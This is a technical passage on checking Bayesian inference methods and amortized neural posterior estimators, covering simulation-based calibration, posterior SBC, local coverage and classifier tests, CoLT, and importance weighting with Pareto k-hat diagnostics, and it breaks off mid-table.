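An inference method that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior passes SBC if the parameters are the only test quantities. The true value is also a draw from the prior, so it is interchangeable with the method's draws and its rank is uniform. The SBC package tutorial *limits of SBC* shows this with a program that omits the likelihood. After 200 simulations, the parameter's ranks showed no sign of the error.

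A method that returns draws from the prior is wrong on nearly every dataset, but its errors cancel across datasets. Suppose θ has a standard normal prior and the data are a single measurement of θ with noise of standard deviation 1. The true value ranks in the upper half of the prior draws 75 per cent of the time when the measurement is positive and 25 per cent of the time when it is negative. Combining the two groups gives 50 per cent, as exact inference would.

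*An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) attributes this weakness to averaging over datasets, which lets biases on different datasets offset one another. Exact cancellation is usually hard to arrange, though. If a method is too high by half a standard deviation on half the datasets and too low by the same amount on the rest, the slopes in the histogram cancel. But the lowest and highest twentieths of the histogram each still get 7.1 per cent of the ranks instead of 5, so enough simulations would reveal the error.

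Modrák and colleagues address this by ranking quantities that depend on both the data and the parameters, especially the likelihood of the whole dataset. In the example with one measurement, the true value has a higher likelihood than a random draw from the prior about 70 per cent of the time. With exact inference, this would be 50 per cent, because the true value would fit the data no better on average than the draws.

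They tested this on a model with two unknown means, whose prior correlation is 0.8, and three pairs of measurements per dataset.

| Error in the computed posterior | Ranks of the parameters | Rank of the likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Equals the prior | No problem found | Large discrepancy after a handful of simulations |
| Ignores one of three data points | No problem found | Reliable detection after about 20 simulations |
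| Ignores one of 20 data points | No problem found | Still a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations |
| Leaves out the correlation between the means | No problem found | Detects the problem before any other quantity tested |

When the method ignored one of 20 points, the likelihood of that single point revealed the mistake much sooner. But an analyst would have to suspect already that the method ignored that point, or test every point separately. The mistake also does less harm in practice, since 19 points give nearly the same posterior as 20.

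Modrák and colleagues also proved that one data-dependent quantity would detect any error at all, given enough simulations:

g(θ, x) = exact posterior density / computed posterior density

A method passes SBC for g only if its posterior is exact for essentially all datasets. Calculating g requires the exact posterior, so nobody can use it directly, but it helps explain why the likelihood is so good at detecting a method that returns the prior. For such a method, g equals p(θ | x)/p(θ), which by Bayes' rule is p(x | θ)/p(x). Since p(x) is constant for a given dataset, ranking by the likelihood gives the same result as ranking by g.

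For the trapped sampler in the two-mode example, g is ½ in the mode that contains the draws and infinite in the other, so the true value would rank 99 in 50.5 per cent of simulations. The likelihood fails in this example because it doesn't distinguish the modes, but the parameter does. Modrák and colleagues recommend using both the individual parameters and the likelihood by default.

Checking the likelihood can be a slow way to find mistakes that involve the prior. In another of their examples, a program converted positive variables in increasing order into four proportions in increasing order. The conversion was correct, but the exponent in the factor that adjusts the probability density for it was off by one. Checks on the smallest proportion and the prior density revealed the error quickly, but checks on the likelihood did not.

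No finite list of practical test quantities detects every wrong posterior. Modrák and colleagues constructed a wrong posterior whose parameters had uniform ranks overall, by making low ranks too common on some datasets and high ranks too common on the rest. Ranking the absolute value of a parameter revealed the error immediately. They could not think of a realistic bug that would produce such a posterior, so they regard this gap as mostly theoretical. Adding test quantities also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent quantities, each tested at the 5 per cent level, an exact method would fail at least one test 64 per cent of the time.

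*Amortized conditional inference under changing parameter information in small-angle X-ray scattering* (2026) supplements calibration checks with a log score, which is the average log probability density that a network gives to the true parameters of new simulations. The exact posterior has the best possible average score, so a network that returned the prior would score worse than one that used the data well. But that best score is usually unknown, so the log score is more useful for comparing two networks than for deciding whether either is accurate.

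### Repeating the check around the observed data

Averaging over simulated datasets can hide an error that occurs only on rare ones, even with well-chosen test quantities. If only 1 per cent of simulated datasets have the two-mode posterior described above and the sampler is exact on the others, each extreme rank gets about 1.25 per cent of the simulations instead of 1 per cent. In 1,000 simulations, that is 12 or 13 cases instead of 10. The difference is well within random variation, so an analyst whose real data give a two-mode posterior would get no warning.

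Säilynoja and colleagues introduced posterior SBC to concentrate the test on datasets like the one observed. They call the ordinary version prior SBC. In the procedure that *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes, the analyst draws a parameter value from the computed posterior for the observed data, simulates a new dataset from it, and runs the inference again on the observed and simulated data together. The analyst then ranks the original parameter value among the draws from this second posterior.

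For a measured throw of 13 metres, the program draws an angle from the posterior for 13 metres and simulates a second throw at that angle. It then computes the posterior given both distances and ranks the angle it used. The proof is the same as before, with the posterior for the first throw replacing the prior. If both inferences are exact, the ranks are uniform.

Säilynoja and colleagues first compared the two versions on a hierarchical model with 50 groups of five measurements. The group averages vary with standard deviation τ, and the measurements within a group vary with standard deviation σ. They wrote the model in the two equivalent ways described for the eight schools and ran Stan on each. In 500 runs of prior SBC, neither way of writing the model showed a noticeable problem. They then ran posterior SBC 500 times on each of two datasets.

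| Dataset | Original version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Groups differ widely, little noise (τ = 1.96, σ = 0.06) | Well calibrated | Upper tails too thin for τ and the overall mean |
| Groups nearly alike, much noise (τ = 0.06, σ = 1.96) | τ often too large | No clear problem, possibly τ slightly too large |

Each version was biased on the dataset that gave it a funnel-shaped posterior. The values 0.06 and 1.96 are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the priors for τ and σ, so datasets this extreme make up only a small part of a prior SBC run.

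R-hat and divergences had also produced warnings in this example, including in many of the prior SBC runs that looked well calibrated overall. Posterior SBC showed which parameters were biased and in what direction, which those standard checks can't show, but it didn't detect a failure they had missed.

The second example fits a predator-prey model to records of hare and lynx pelts from 1900 to 1920. Prior SBC found a possible problem, but posterior SBC found none. The priors allowed combinations of growth and death rates that produced unrealistic populations, and Stan had difficulty with some of the resulting datasets. The real data ruled out those combinations. Posterior SBC was also faster, taking about 18 seconds per run (2.5 hours for 500 runs) compared with 94 seconds for prior SBC (6.5 hours for 250 runs).

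In the third example, Säilynoja and colleagues tested amortized networks on two models of how people make quick decisions. The models combine response times with brain measurements, and their unknowns include how long a person takes to encode what they see. The researchers trained one network for each model and applied both networks to two real datasets.

| Network | Prior SBC | Posterior SBC, first dataset | Posterior SBC, second dataset |
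|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Satisfactory | Minor problems | Within the expected range |
| Model 2 | Satisfactory | Severe error in average encoding time | Severe error in average encoding time |

Both networks performed well on average over the simulated data, but the one for model 2 was unreliable near the data of interest. This failure doesn't by itself mean that model 2 is wrong about human decisions, because the rule for updating a posterior holds even under a wrong model, and exact inference would therefore have passed. The network's error may still have arisen because the real data differed from anything in the training simulations.

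Posterior SBC requires a method that can handle the observed and simulated data together. MCMC usually can, though each run takes more computation. A network that accepts only one observation can't, so its makers would have to train it on pairs of observations as well. Säilynoja and colleagues trained their networks on datasets of 50 to 150 observations and ran prior SBC at both the original dataset size and twice that size.

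Doubling the data also changes the posterior, which usually becomes narrower and may be easier or harder to compute. If this is a concern, one suggested remedy is to use random subsets of the observed data, so that the combined dataset is no larger than the original.

### Errors that posterior SBC inherits

Prior SBC draws its true values from the prior, independently of the method under test, whereas posterior SBC draws them from the method itself. Säilynoja and colleagues argue that this dependence rarely matters, because a biased method is very unlikely to make errors that remain consistent when it receives more data. Missing modes are an important exception.

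In the example where the data depend only on θ², suppose the sampler picks a sign at random each time it runs. If its draws for the observed data are all positive, every parameter used in posterior SBC is positive. When the sampler then runs on the combined data, it picks the negative mode half the time, and in those runs the positive parameter ranks above all 99 draws. Rank 99 gets 50.5 per cent of the simulations, so the test correctly fails.

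Suppose the sampler always ends up in the positive mode, perhaps because its starting points are always positive. The parameters and the new draws are all positive, the ranks are exactly uniform, and the sampler passes although it has missed half the posterior. No test quantity would reveal the error, because the sampler's draws come from the exact posteriors under a different prior that allows only positive values. Any other method that is exact for the wrong prior passes posterior SBC too.

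Prior SBC detects both mistakes. If a sampler always chooses the positive mode, half the true values are negative and lie below every draw, so 50.5 per cent of the simulations have rank 0. Talts and colleagues fitted a regression with a prior ten times narrower than the one used to simulate the data, and the histogram was clearly ∪-shaped.

This weakness of posterior SBC particularly affects networks. Because its weights are fixed, a network that has learned to omit a mode may omit it every time, whereas randomly started chains will sometimes disagree. Prior SBC can find a mode that the method omits on many datasets, and posterior SBC can find inconsistent answers near the observed data, so running both gives better protection. Both checks could still miss a mode that the network consistently omits on only a few datasets.

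### Seconds for a network, hours for a sampler

Both versions of SBC can be applied to networks as well as samplers. The main difference is computing time. For MCMC, each simulated dataset requires a complete new run. At 94 seconds per run, 10,000 prior SBC simulations of the predator-prey model would take nearly 11 days if done one after another, although an analyst could divide them among many computers. A trained network needs only one pass per dataset, and Säilynoja and colleagues put the time for SBC at a few seconds.

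More simulations make the test more sensitive. The expected share of ranks in the lowest twentieth is 5 per cent, and the standard error of the observed share is 1.4 percentage points with 250 simulations and 0.2 points with 10,000. Modrák and colleagues advise against dividing SBC results by type of dataset in most cases, because each group would contain too few simulations. That objection is much weaker for a network, since another 100,000 simulated datasets may take little computing time if the simulator is fast.

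Such checks are now routine for inference networks. *BayesFlow 2* (2026) describes a widely used Python package for amortized inference in which a single command produces diagnostics after training, including a calibration plot.

The result also applies more directly to an amortized network than to some other methods. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) compares amortized networks with networks that users train afresh for each dataset. Testing networks of the second kind means training a new one for every simulation, so the result describes the training procedure rather than the network that analyses the real data. Testing an amortized network checks the same weights that will analyse the real data. MCMC falls in between, because the program and its settings stay the same but the chains that produce the final answer are new.

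Like other checks on the computation, SBC can't detect that the model is wrong about the world with either method. But it can reveal some mistakes when testing a sampler that it misses when testing a network. A sampler's likelihood is usually written separately from the simulator, so SBC can reveal that the two disagree, whereas a network learns from the simulator itself. If a programmer enters gravity as 8.9 instead of 9.8 in the simulator, a sampler with the correct likelihood will fail SBC given enough simulations, while a well-trained network will pass because its training and test data contain the same mistake.

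## Checking an amortized network from its samples

R-hat and effective sample size can't reveal errors in a single network. The network makes each draw from fresh random noise, so the draws are independent. R-hat is therefore close to 1 and the effective sample size equals the number of draws, however wrong the network is. Suppose a network puts 98 per cent of its probability on 25° for a throw of 13 metres, and 1 per cent on each of the other two angles. Four batches of 1,000 draws would all have means near 25.6°, and the pooled mean would have a Monte Carlo standard error of 0.07°, but the exact posterior mean is 41.2°.

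R-hat is informative for Markov chains because their starting points influence them less the longer they run. A network's bias comes from its training, so the nearest equivalent to starting a new chain is training another network.

### Agreement between separately trained networks

An analyst can train several networks from different random initial weights, give them all the same measurement, and treat the draws from each network as a chain. *BayesFlow 2* suggests comparing networks in this way, though without R-hat, to find out how much the results depend on the training settings. With plenty of draws from each network,

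R-hat ≈ √(1 + variance of the networks' means / average variance within a network)

R-hat across the networks exceeds 1.01 when the standard deviation of their means is more than about 0.14 posterior standard deviations. Taking more draws from the networks doesn't lower it, whereas running chains for longer usually does. The analyst has to improve the networks, for example by training them on more simulations.

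A high R-hat shows that at least some of the networks are wrong. A low R-hat is weaker evidence than it is for chains, because networks can share errors from a shared simulator, training data or architecture. Suppose every network can output only a single bell curve. For the 13-metre throw, the training objective favours the curve that matches the posterior's mean and standard deviation, which are about 41° and 19°. Well-trained networks would all output this curve, so R-hat would be close to 1. But the curve puts 39 per cent of its probability between 35° and 55°, where the exact posterior has 5 per cent.

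As with chains, R-hat measures only how much the networks disagree, so it cannot detect errors they share. Varying the architecture and giving each network its own simulations makes shared errors less likely, but this requires more computation, and any mistake in the simulator still affects every network.

Vasist, Mollière and colleagues (2025), in *Panchromatic characterization of the Y0 brown dwarf WISEP J173835.52+273258.9 using JWST/MIRI*, compared networks on the spectrum of a brown dwarf, an object between a planet and a star in mass. They tried 128 network configurations and used the best twelve to infer 26 properties of the object. The twelve gave almost the same results, which suggests that the answer didn't depend much on the details of the network. However, all twelve were the same general type of network and learned from the same 3.7 million simulated spectra.

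### Expected coverage

Expected coverage is the proportion of simulated datasets for which the network's credible region contains the parameter that produced the data. The usual choice is the highest-density region, the smallest set of parameter values that holds a given share of the network's probability. In symbols,

coverage at level 1 − α = P(θ is in the network's 1 − α region for x)

where θ comes from the prior and x from the simulator. If the network is exact, its 90 per cent regions contain the truth 90 per cent of the time. Lower coverage means that the network is overconfident on average, and higher coverage means that it is underconfident.

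Deistler and colleagues describe this check as a special case of simulation-based calibration (SBC). It ranks the true parameters by the probability density the network assigns them, instead of ranking each parameter by its value, so it can detect errors in how parameters vary together. Suppose two parameters have standard normal posteriors with a correlation of 0.8, and a network gets each distribution right but treats the parameters as independent. Ranking each parameter separately would not reveal the error. But the network's 50 per cent regions contain the true parameters about 58 per cent of the time, and its 90 per cent regions contain them about 88 per cent of the time. With 5,000 simulations, the standard errors are 0.7 and 0.4 percentage points, so both differences would be clear.

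Expected coverage averages over datasets, as SBC on the parameters alone does, so a network can pass both checks by returning the prior for every dataset. If a network fails, expected coverage doesn't identify which parameter caused the failure.

### The overconfidence studies

In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) measured expected coverage for two amortized methods and five methods that approximate the posterior for one dataset at a time. Their seven test problems included a queue, an epidemic, a predator-prey model and gravitational waves from colliding black holes. They gave each method budgets of between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. For the amortized methods, they trained five networks at each budget and tested them on at least 5,000 new simulations. For the other methods, they repeated the whole inference on 300 datasets.

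Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Using few simulations made this more common, but using many didn't always prevent it. The amortized methods tended to be less overconfident than the others. They also took much less computation to test, at about 200 days of processor time per method compared with 2,800.

Hermans and colleagues argue that scientists should prefer credible regions that are too wide to ones that are too narrow. A region that is too narrow can rule out the true value and send research in the wrong direction, while one that is too wide only fails to rule out some false values. This is a reasonable priority for testing theories, but a posterior that is too wide is still inaccurate. It can exaggerate the probability of a rare event, which can do harm when a decision depends on that probability.

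Averaging the outputs of several networks has had some success in reducing overconfidence. Hermans and colleagues tried this with groups of five. When they trained all five on the same data, the average consistently had higher coverage than a typical member, although it was sometimes still overconfident. When they trained each network on a different random resample of the data, coverage didn't always improve.

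Averaging widens the posterior because the variance of the combined draws is the average variance within the networks plus the variance of their means. Suppose each network's posterior is normal with half the correct standard deviation, and its centre is off by a random error whose standard deviation is also half the correct one. A single network's 90 per cent interval then contains the truth 54 per cent of the time. Averaging many such networks raises this to 76 per cent, but if they all have the same error, averaging changes nothing. R-hat across networks is roughly the factor by which averaging increases the standard deviation.

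The other remedy changes the training. Arnaud Delaunoy's thesis, *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, develops a method called balancing, first for networks that learn to distinguish matching pairs of parameters and data from randomly mismatched ones. Such a network outputs the probability that a pair matches. Balancing penalizes the network when its average output on matching pairs and its average output on mismatched pairs don't add up to one. The penalty discourages unjustified confidence, but it doesn't force the network to be informative, because a classifier that always outputs one half meets the condition just as the ideal classifier does. In Delaunoy's experiments, balanced methods were often either close to calibrated or underconfident.

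The thesis also treats the network's weights as uncertain and averages over them, using a prior designed for this kind of inference. This reduced overconfidence even with few training simulations. Neither approach guarantees good coverage. Thiele (2026), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, still considers accurate inference from limited simulations the most important unsolved problem for applications in those fields.

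### Local coverage tests

Good average coverage can hide errors on particular datasets. *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms* (Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2021) proves that the standard rank check passes any method that returns the exact posterior given only part of the information in the data. In the extreme case, the method ignores the data and returns the prior.

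Their local coverage test estimates how coverage varies with the data. It needs the trained network, a set of new simulated pairs and a regression method, which can be anything from a simple smoother to another neural network. For a single parameter, the test has four steps:

1. For each simulated pair, calculate the probability that the network puts below the true parameter.
2. Choose a level α, such as 0.5, and record whether that probability is less than α.
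3. Use regression to predict this yes-or-no result from the data, which gives an estimate r(α, x) of how often it happens for datasets like x.
4. Repeat for a range of levels and average (r(α, x) − α)² over them for the dataset of interest.

The network is exact at x if and only if r(α, x) equals α at every level α. In the earlier example with a standard normal prior and one noisy measurement, a network that returns the prior always puts its median at 0. The true parameter is below 0 in 24 per cent of cases when the measurement is 1 and in 76 per cent when it is −1. The regression can detect both errors, although they cancel in an ordinary rank check.

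Because the regression is imperfect, the average in step 4 is above zero even for an exact network. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace the probabilities from step 1 with uniform random numbers, as exact inference would produce, and repeat the regressions many times. The p-value is the proportion of repetitions that give a larger average than the original. With 20 levels and 200 repetitions, this takes 4,020 regressions, including the original 20. You can then reuse the estimates for other datasets. Plotting r(α, x) against α shows whether the posterior is too high, too low, too wide or too narrow.

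Zhao and colleagues found that the test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real error, depends on how well the regression predicts. They recommend choosing the regression method with the lowest error on held-out simulations, and correcting for multiple testing when examining many datasets.

### The local classifier test

*L-C2ST* (Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues, 2023), short for local classifier two-sample test, uses a classifier instead of a regression on coverage. An ordinary classifier two-sample test checks whether a classifier can distinguish exact posterior draws from the network's draws. If it does no better than guessing, the two distributions appear to match. But this test requires many exact posterior draws for the dataset of interest, and having those would make the network unnecessary.

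L-C2ST avoids this by learning from many simulated datasets, each of which supplies one exact draw. The analyst takes new simulated pairs (θ, x), asks the network for one draw of θ for each x, and trains a classifier to tell the true parameters from the network's draws when it also sees x. The best possible classifier gives the probability that θ is the true parameter as

d(θ, x) = p(θ | x) / (p(θ | x) + q(θ | x))

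where p is the exact posterior and q is the network's. If the two are equal at x, this probability is one half for every θ. To test the real observation x₀, the analyst takes draws from the network and calculates

T = average of (d(θ, x₀) − ½)²

With a perfect classifier and unlimited draws, T is zero only if the network is exact at x₀.

This test can detect a missing mode even though it evaluates the classifier only at the network's own draws. Suppose a network puts all its probability on 25° for the 13-metre throw. The exact probability of that angle is 0.571, so the ideal classifier outputs 0.571/1.571, or 0.36, and T is 0.019. Omitting the other angles makes the network draw 25° too often, and the classifier has learned to detect this excess from throws with known angles. Small missing modes are much harder to detect. If the missing mode holds 5 per cent of the probability, the classifier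 outputs 0.487 at the network's draws, and T is only 0.00016.

Linhart and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind their guarantee are "never met in practice", since data are finite and nobody knows the best classifier. They randomly shuffle the labels and retrain the classifier many times to find out how large T can be by chance. The retraining takes the most computation, but they can then use the trained classifiers to test any observation.

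The test takes less computation for normalizing flows. Because a flow is reversible, an analyst can run the true parameters backwards through it. If the flow is exact, the result is standard normal noise for every dataset. The classifier then only has to distinguish these reversed parameters from fresh noise. The classifiers that set the chance level no longer depend on the network being tested, so the analyst can train them once and reuse them for other networks.

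On two standard benchmark problems, L-C2ST gave results comparable to those of the ordinary test with exact posterior draws and outperformed a local test based on highest-density regions.

Vasist and colleagues applied L-C2ST to the real brown dwarf spectrum, combining 15 small classifiers trained on 50,000 samples. They found no significant error in the network's posterior and concluded that it was close to the exact one. The result doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the test may have had little power with 26 parameters and a complicated spectrum. They also describe the 50,000 samples as coming from the training set. If the network had already learned from these simulations, its errors on new data could be larger, which is why Linhart and colleagues use separate simulations for the test.

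### The conditional localization test

In Thiele's intuitive description of calibration, somebody hides the true parameter among draws from the network. If the network is exact, no strategy can pick it out more often than chance. SBC uses a few fixed strategies, such as looking for the smallest value. Chen, Bansal and Scott (2025), in *CoLT*, instead train a neural network to search for a strategy that works.

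The conditional localization test (CoLT) needs simulated pairs of parameters and datasets, and many draws from the network for each dataset. A second network, the localizer, chooses a reference point for each dataset. The program then calculates U, the proportion of draws closer to that point than the true parameter is. If the posterior is exact, U is uniform between 0 and 1 wherever the localizer puts the point. Training adjusts the localizer to make U as far from uniform as possible. The program then applies the trained localizer to new simulations and tests whether U is uniform with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which gives a p-value.

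Putting the reference point at the exact posterior mean is an effective way to detect a network that returns the prior. The true parameter is then usually closer to the point than most of the draws are, so U is often small. Chen and colleagues proved that U is uniform for every choice of reference points only if the network is exact for essentially all datasets.

An experiment measured how often several tests detected a network that returned the prior. Each test used 100 simulated pairs and had a false alarm rate of about 5 per cent. One version of CoLT measured ordinary distances between parameters, and the other also learned its own measure of distance.

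| Data values, parameters | CoLT, ordinary distance | CoLT, learned distance | Classifier test | SBC on parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 5% |
| 10, 10 | 100% | 78% | 100% | 3% |
| 50, 10 | 100% | 69% | 85% | 5% |
| 100, 100 | 100% | 45% | 12% | 4% |

The classifier test in this comparison covers all datasets together, so the figures don't measure the power of L-C2ST. The classifier test also used one network draw for each simulated dataset, while CoLT used 500, so CoLT had much more information about the network.

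The learned distance did worse here but better on posteriors concentrated along thin curved shapes. In one test, the exact posterior had the shape of a branching tree and the faulty one added a little noise to it. CoLT with a learned distance detected the fault 88 per cent of the time, while the classifier test never did. So an analyst who doesn't know what kind of error to expect can't tell in advance which version will be more sensitive.

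Although its name includes "localization", CoLT returns a single p-value for all datasets together. The localizer prevents errors in opposite directions from cancelling, but an error that occurs on few datasets still has little effect on the test. If the network is wrong on only 1 per cent of datasets, the cumulative distribution of U differs from uniform by at most 0.01. A difference of that size reaches the usual 5 per cent significance threshold of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test only with more than 18,000 simulations.

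### When the test is itself a trained network

All three tests depend on a regression, classifier or localizer that may be badly trained, and Deistler and colleagues warn that this can make the results misleading. A poor classifier is much more likely to miss an error than to falsely report one, because the shuffled labels show how it behaves when there is no error to find. A classifier that has learned nothing outputs a probability of one half for every input, so every network passes.

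A significant result from a local test can also be misleading about where the error is. The shuffled labels and uniform random numbers represent a network that is right on every dataset. If the network is exact for the real observation but wrong for similar ones, a smooth regression or classifier may spread the error to the real observation, and the test may then reject a correct posterior. The same smoothing may hide an error that affects only a small group of datasets.

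The number of simulated datasets that resemble the real one limits what any of these methods can detect. If 1 in 1,000 does, 50,000 simulations provide about 50 useful cases. With 50 cases, the standard error of an estimated 90 per cent coverage is about 4 percentage points, so a true coverage of 85 per cent would be hard to distinguish from 90. Thiele notes that local tests may be impractical for this reason when simulations take a lot of computation.

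To judge how much a passed test shows, an analyst can deliberately damage the network, for example by shifting its draws by half a standard deviation or deleting one mode, and then run the test again. If the test doesn't detect the damage, passing it is little evidence that the original network was free of a similar error.

### Real data unlike the simulations

Coverage, SBC and the trained tests all take their true parameters from the simulator, so they can't show how a network behaves on data that the simulator never produces. L-C2ST will still return a p-value for such an observation, but the p-value is an extrapolation because the classifier has no relevant training examples. Comparing separately trained networks on the real observation is somewhat more useful. Disagreement would be a warning, although the networks could also extrapolate to the same wrong answer.

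A more direct approach is to check whether the observation looks like the simulations. Deistler and colleagues suggest first plotting summaries of the simulated data and checking whether the real values fall within their range. A stricter check is to train another network to estimate the probability density of simulated datasets, then see whether the real dataset has an unusually low density. An analyst can do both before training the inference network. But an observation can look typical in the chosen summaries and still differ in some way that affects the posterior.

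Additional real measurements can expose problems that simulations miss. Using only near-infrared data, Vasist and colleagues estimated a brown dwarf's mass at about 40 times Jupiter's. The results fitted the near-infrared spectrum but failed to predict the mid-infrared one. Using both datasets lowered the estimate to about 13 Jupiter masses, which agreed better with theories of how such objects evolve. The failed prediction didn't show whether the model or the network was at fault, but tests on simulated near-infrared data probably wouldn't have revealed the problem.

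Carzon, Masserano and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models*, studied a network that estimated the properties of stars after training on an unrepresentative selection of stars. For large ranges of those properties, regions that should have contained the true values 90 per cent of the time almost never did. They corrected the regions using stars with known properties, which restored coverage to about 90 per cent throughout. The mix of stars in the correction data can differ from the mix under study, but the same physical process must produce both.

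Some of this failure may not be inference error. Carzon and colleagues require 90 per cent coverage for every possible true value, whereas an exact Bayesian posterior guarantees it only on average over the prior. In the example with a standard normal prior and one noisy measurement, the exact 90 per cent interval contains a true value of 3 only 25 per cent of the time, because the prior pulls the estimate towards 0. A perfect sampler with the same unsuitable prior would have the same problem.

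When the data are unusual for the model as a whole, a converged sampler still gives the stated model's posterior, but an amortized network may not. *BayesFlow 2* describes one remedy, adding corrupted or extreme data to the training simulations, which makes the network more robust but somewhat less accurate on ordinary data.

### Do networks lack convergence diagnostics?

The draws of a single network offer no equivalent of convergence diagnostics. Comparing several networks resembles R-hat, but it lacks the theory that makes R-hat useful. A chain that runs long enough converges to the posterior regardless of its starting point. No similar result guarantees that another training run will correct a given network's error on a given dataset.

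Coverage and classifier tests can detect an amortized network's errors because they compare its samples with known true parameters, which R-hat doesn't do for a sampler. They can therefore find a bias that every network shares, including a missing mode. The same tests would work on MCMC, but they would usually take far more computation.

Hermans and colleagues knew of no coverage study of MCMC like their own, but expected that one would find similar overconfidence.

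A sampler's main remaining advantage is that its diagnostics apply directly to the real observation, without needing similar simulations. If they reveal slow mixing, the analyst can run the chains longer or change the sampler for that dataset alone. This advantage matters most for unusual observations, where a network has had the least training and local tests have the fewest examples to learn from. The advantage is smaller when the posterior has several modes, because chains that all miss the same mode can still pass R-hat.

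## Using the target density to correct and check a network

Coverage tests and trained classifiers evaluate a network on simulated datasets. An analyst who can compute the target density can check and correct the network's answer for the real dataset more directly, by comparing the target density with the network's own density at each draw. This requires a model with a computable likelihood and a network, such as a normalizing flow, that gives the density of its draws. The comparison provides no information about regions where the network produces no draws.

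### Weighting the network's draws

The importance weight of a draw is the target density divided by the network's density:

w(θ) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / q(θ | x)

The weight is large where the network puts too little probability and small where it puts too much. The network produces draws in proportion to q, so multiplying each draw's contribution by w replaces q with the target density. For any quantity h(θ), such as the angle itself, the average of w(θ)h(θ) over many draws therefore approaches the integral of h times the target density. The average of w(θ) alone approaches the integral of the target density, which is the normalizing constant. Dividing the first average by the second gives an estimate of the posterior mean:

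posterior mean of h ≈ Σ wᵢ h(θᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

A constant factor in all the weights cancels, so the analyst doesn't need to know the normalizing constant.

The overconfident network from the thrown-ball example puts 98 per cent of its probability on 25° for a throw of 13 metres, and weighting corrects this.

| Angle | Network's probability | Target density | Weight | Probability after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
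| 25° | 0.98 | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.571 |
| 45° | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.048 |
| 65° | 0.01 | 0.040 | 4.0 | 0.381 |

The mean angle moves from 25.6° to the correct 41.2°. But one draw at 65° now counts as much as 65 draws at 25°, and only about 10 draws in 1,000 land there, so the corrected estimate is noisy. If independent draws each have variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ² Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)². This is the variance of a plain average of

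ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

draws. Here 1,000 draws have an effective sample size of about 66, or an efficiency of 6.6 per cent. A Markov chain loses effective draws because successive draws resemble each other, whereas weighted draws lose them because their weights are unequal.

A network that matches the posterior exactly gives equal weights and an efficiency of 100 per cent. The check applies to one dataset at a time, so errors on other datasets can't cancel out an error on that one. For example, a network that returned the prior would pass simulation-based calibration (SBC) on the parameters, but its efficiency for the 13-metre throw would be only 55 per cent.

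### Heavy tails and Pareto k-hat

When a few rare draws have enormous weights, the estimates depend on whether those draws happen to turn up. This is typical of a network that is too narrow. If the posterior is a standard normal distribution and the network returns a normal distribution with the right mean but a standard deviation s below 1, the weight is proportional to

exp[θ² (1/s² − 1)/2]

which grows very quickly away from the centre. If s is below about 0.71, the variance of the weights is infinite. The formula for the ESS still gives a finite number for any set of draws, so it can look acceptable when it shouldn't.

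Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, estimate how heavy the tail is and stabilize the largest weights at the same time. Their method uses the generalized Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a weight above t eventually falls in proportion to t^(−1/k) when k is positive. It has four steps:

1. Select the largest weights, up to a fifth of the draws or three times the square root of their number, whichever is smaller. For 2,000 draws this is 134 weights.
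2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to them. The estimate of k is k-hat.
3. Replace these weights with the values that an ordered sample from the fitted distribution would be expected to have, but never go above the largest original weight.
4. Warn the user if k-hat is above 0.7.

In the normal example, k is 1 − s². A network with 90 per cent of the correct standard deviation has a k of 0.19, and one with half has a k of 0.75. When k is below 0.5, the variance of the weights is finite and the error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. Between 0.5 and 0.7 the variance is infinite, but in simulations by Vehtari and colleagues the smoothed estimates still converged at a useful rate. Above 0.7, convergence was impractically slow.

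The threshold is stricter for small samples. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) gives the current version for S draws:

k-hat < min(1 − 1/log₁₀(S), 0.7)

The limit is 0.5 for 100 draws and reaches 0.7 at about 2,200. Analysts rarely try to correct a worse network by taking more draws, probably because the number required grows so quickly. Solving the first part for S gives 100,000 draws for a k of 0.8 and 10 billion for a k of 0.9.

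A low k-hat shows that the correction is likely to work, but the uncorrected draws may still be inaccurate. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019) compared two approximations to the eight-schools posterior. Before weighting, the one with a k-hat of 0.40 was less accurate than the one with a k-hat of 0.55, but after weighting it was more accurate. This happened because k-hat responds mainly to tails that are too thin. A network whose posterior is three times too wide has bounded weights and therefore a low k-hat, even though its intervals are useless without the weights.

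A high k-hat is also hard to interpret. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* notes that k-hat tends to rise with the number of parameters, because matching the whole joint distribution gets harder, and that an approximation with a high k-hat may still be useful for some purposes.

### When the network misses a mode

Suppose a posterior has 70 per cent of its probability in a bell curve centred at −5 and 30 per cent in another centred at +5, each with a standard deviation of 1. A network returns only the curve at −5. At each of its draws, the exact posterior density is 0.7 times the network's density, so every weight equals 0.7 times the normalizing constant.

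Since the weights are equal, applying them changes nothing. With 10,000 draws, the ESS is 10,000 and the estimated mean is −5.00 with a standard error of 0.01, but the true mean is −2. Pareto smoothing doesn't help, because equal weights have no tail to fit.

*Yes, but Did It Work?* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) describes the same failure with modes that hold 80 and 20 per cent of the probability, where k is 0. It also points out that multiplying every weight by a constant leaves k-hat unchanged. An analyst can therefore compute k-hat without the normalizing constant, but for the same reason the factor of 0.7 has no effect on the result.

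The tail of the network's bell curve does extend to +5, but only about one draw in two million lands close enough to the other mode for its weight to change noticeably. The efficiency would be below 10⁻⁴² with unlimited draws, but any realistic number of draws gives an estimate of 100 per cent.

The result is very different if the network gives the second mode even a small share of its probability.

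| Network's probability at +5 | Chance that 10,000 draws all miss it | Typical efficiency if they find it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 69% |
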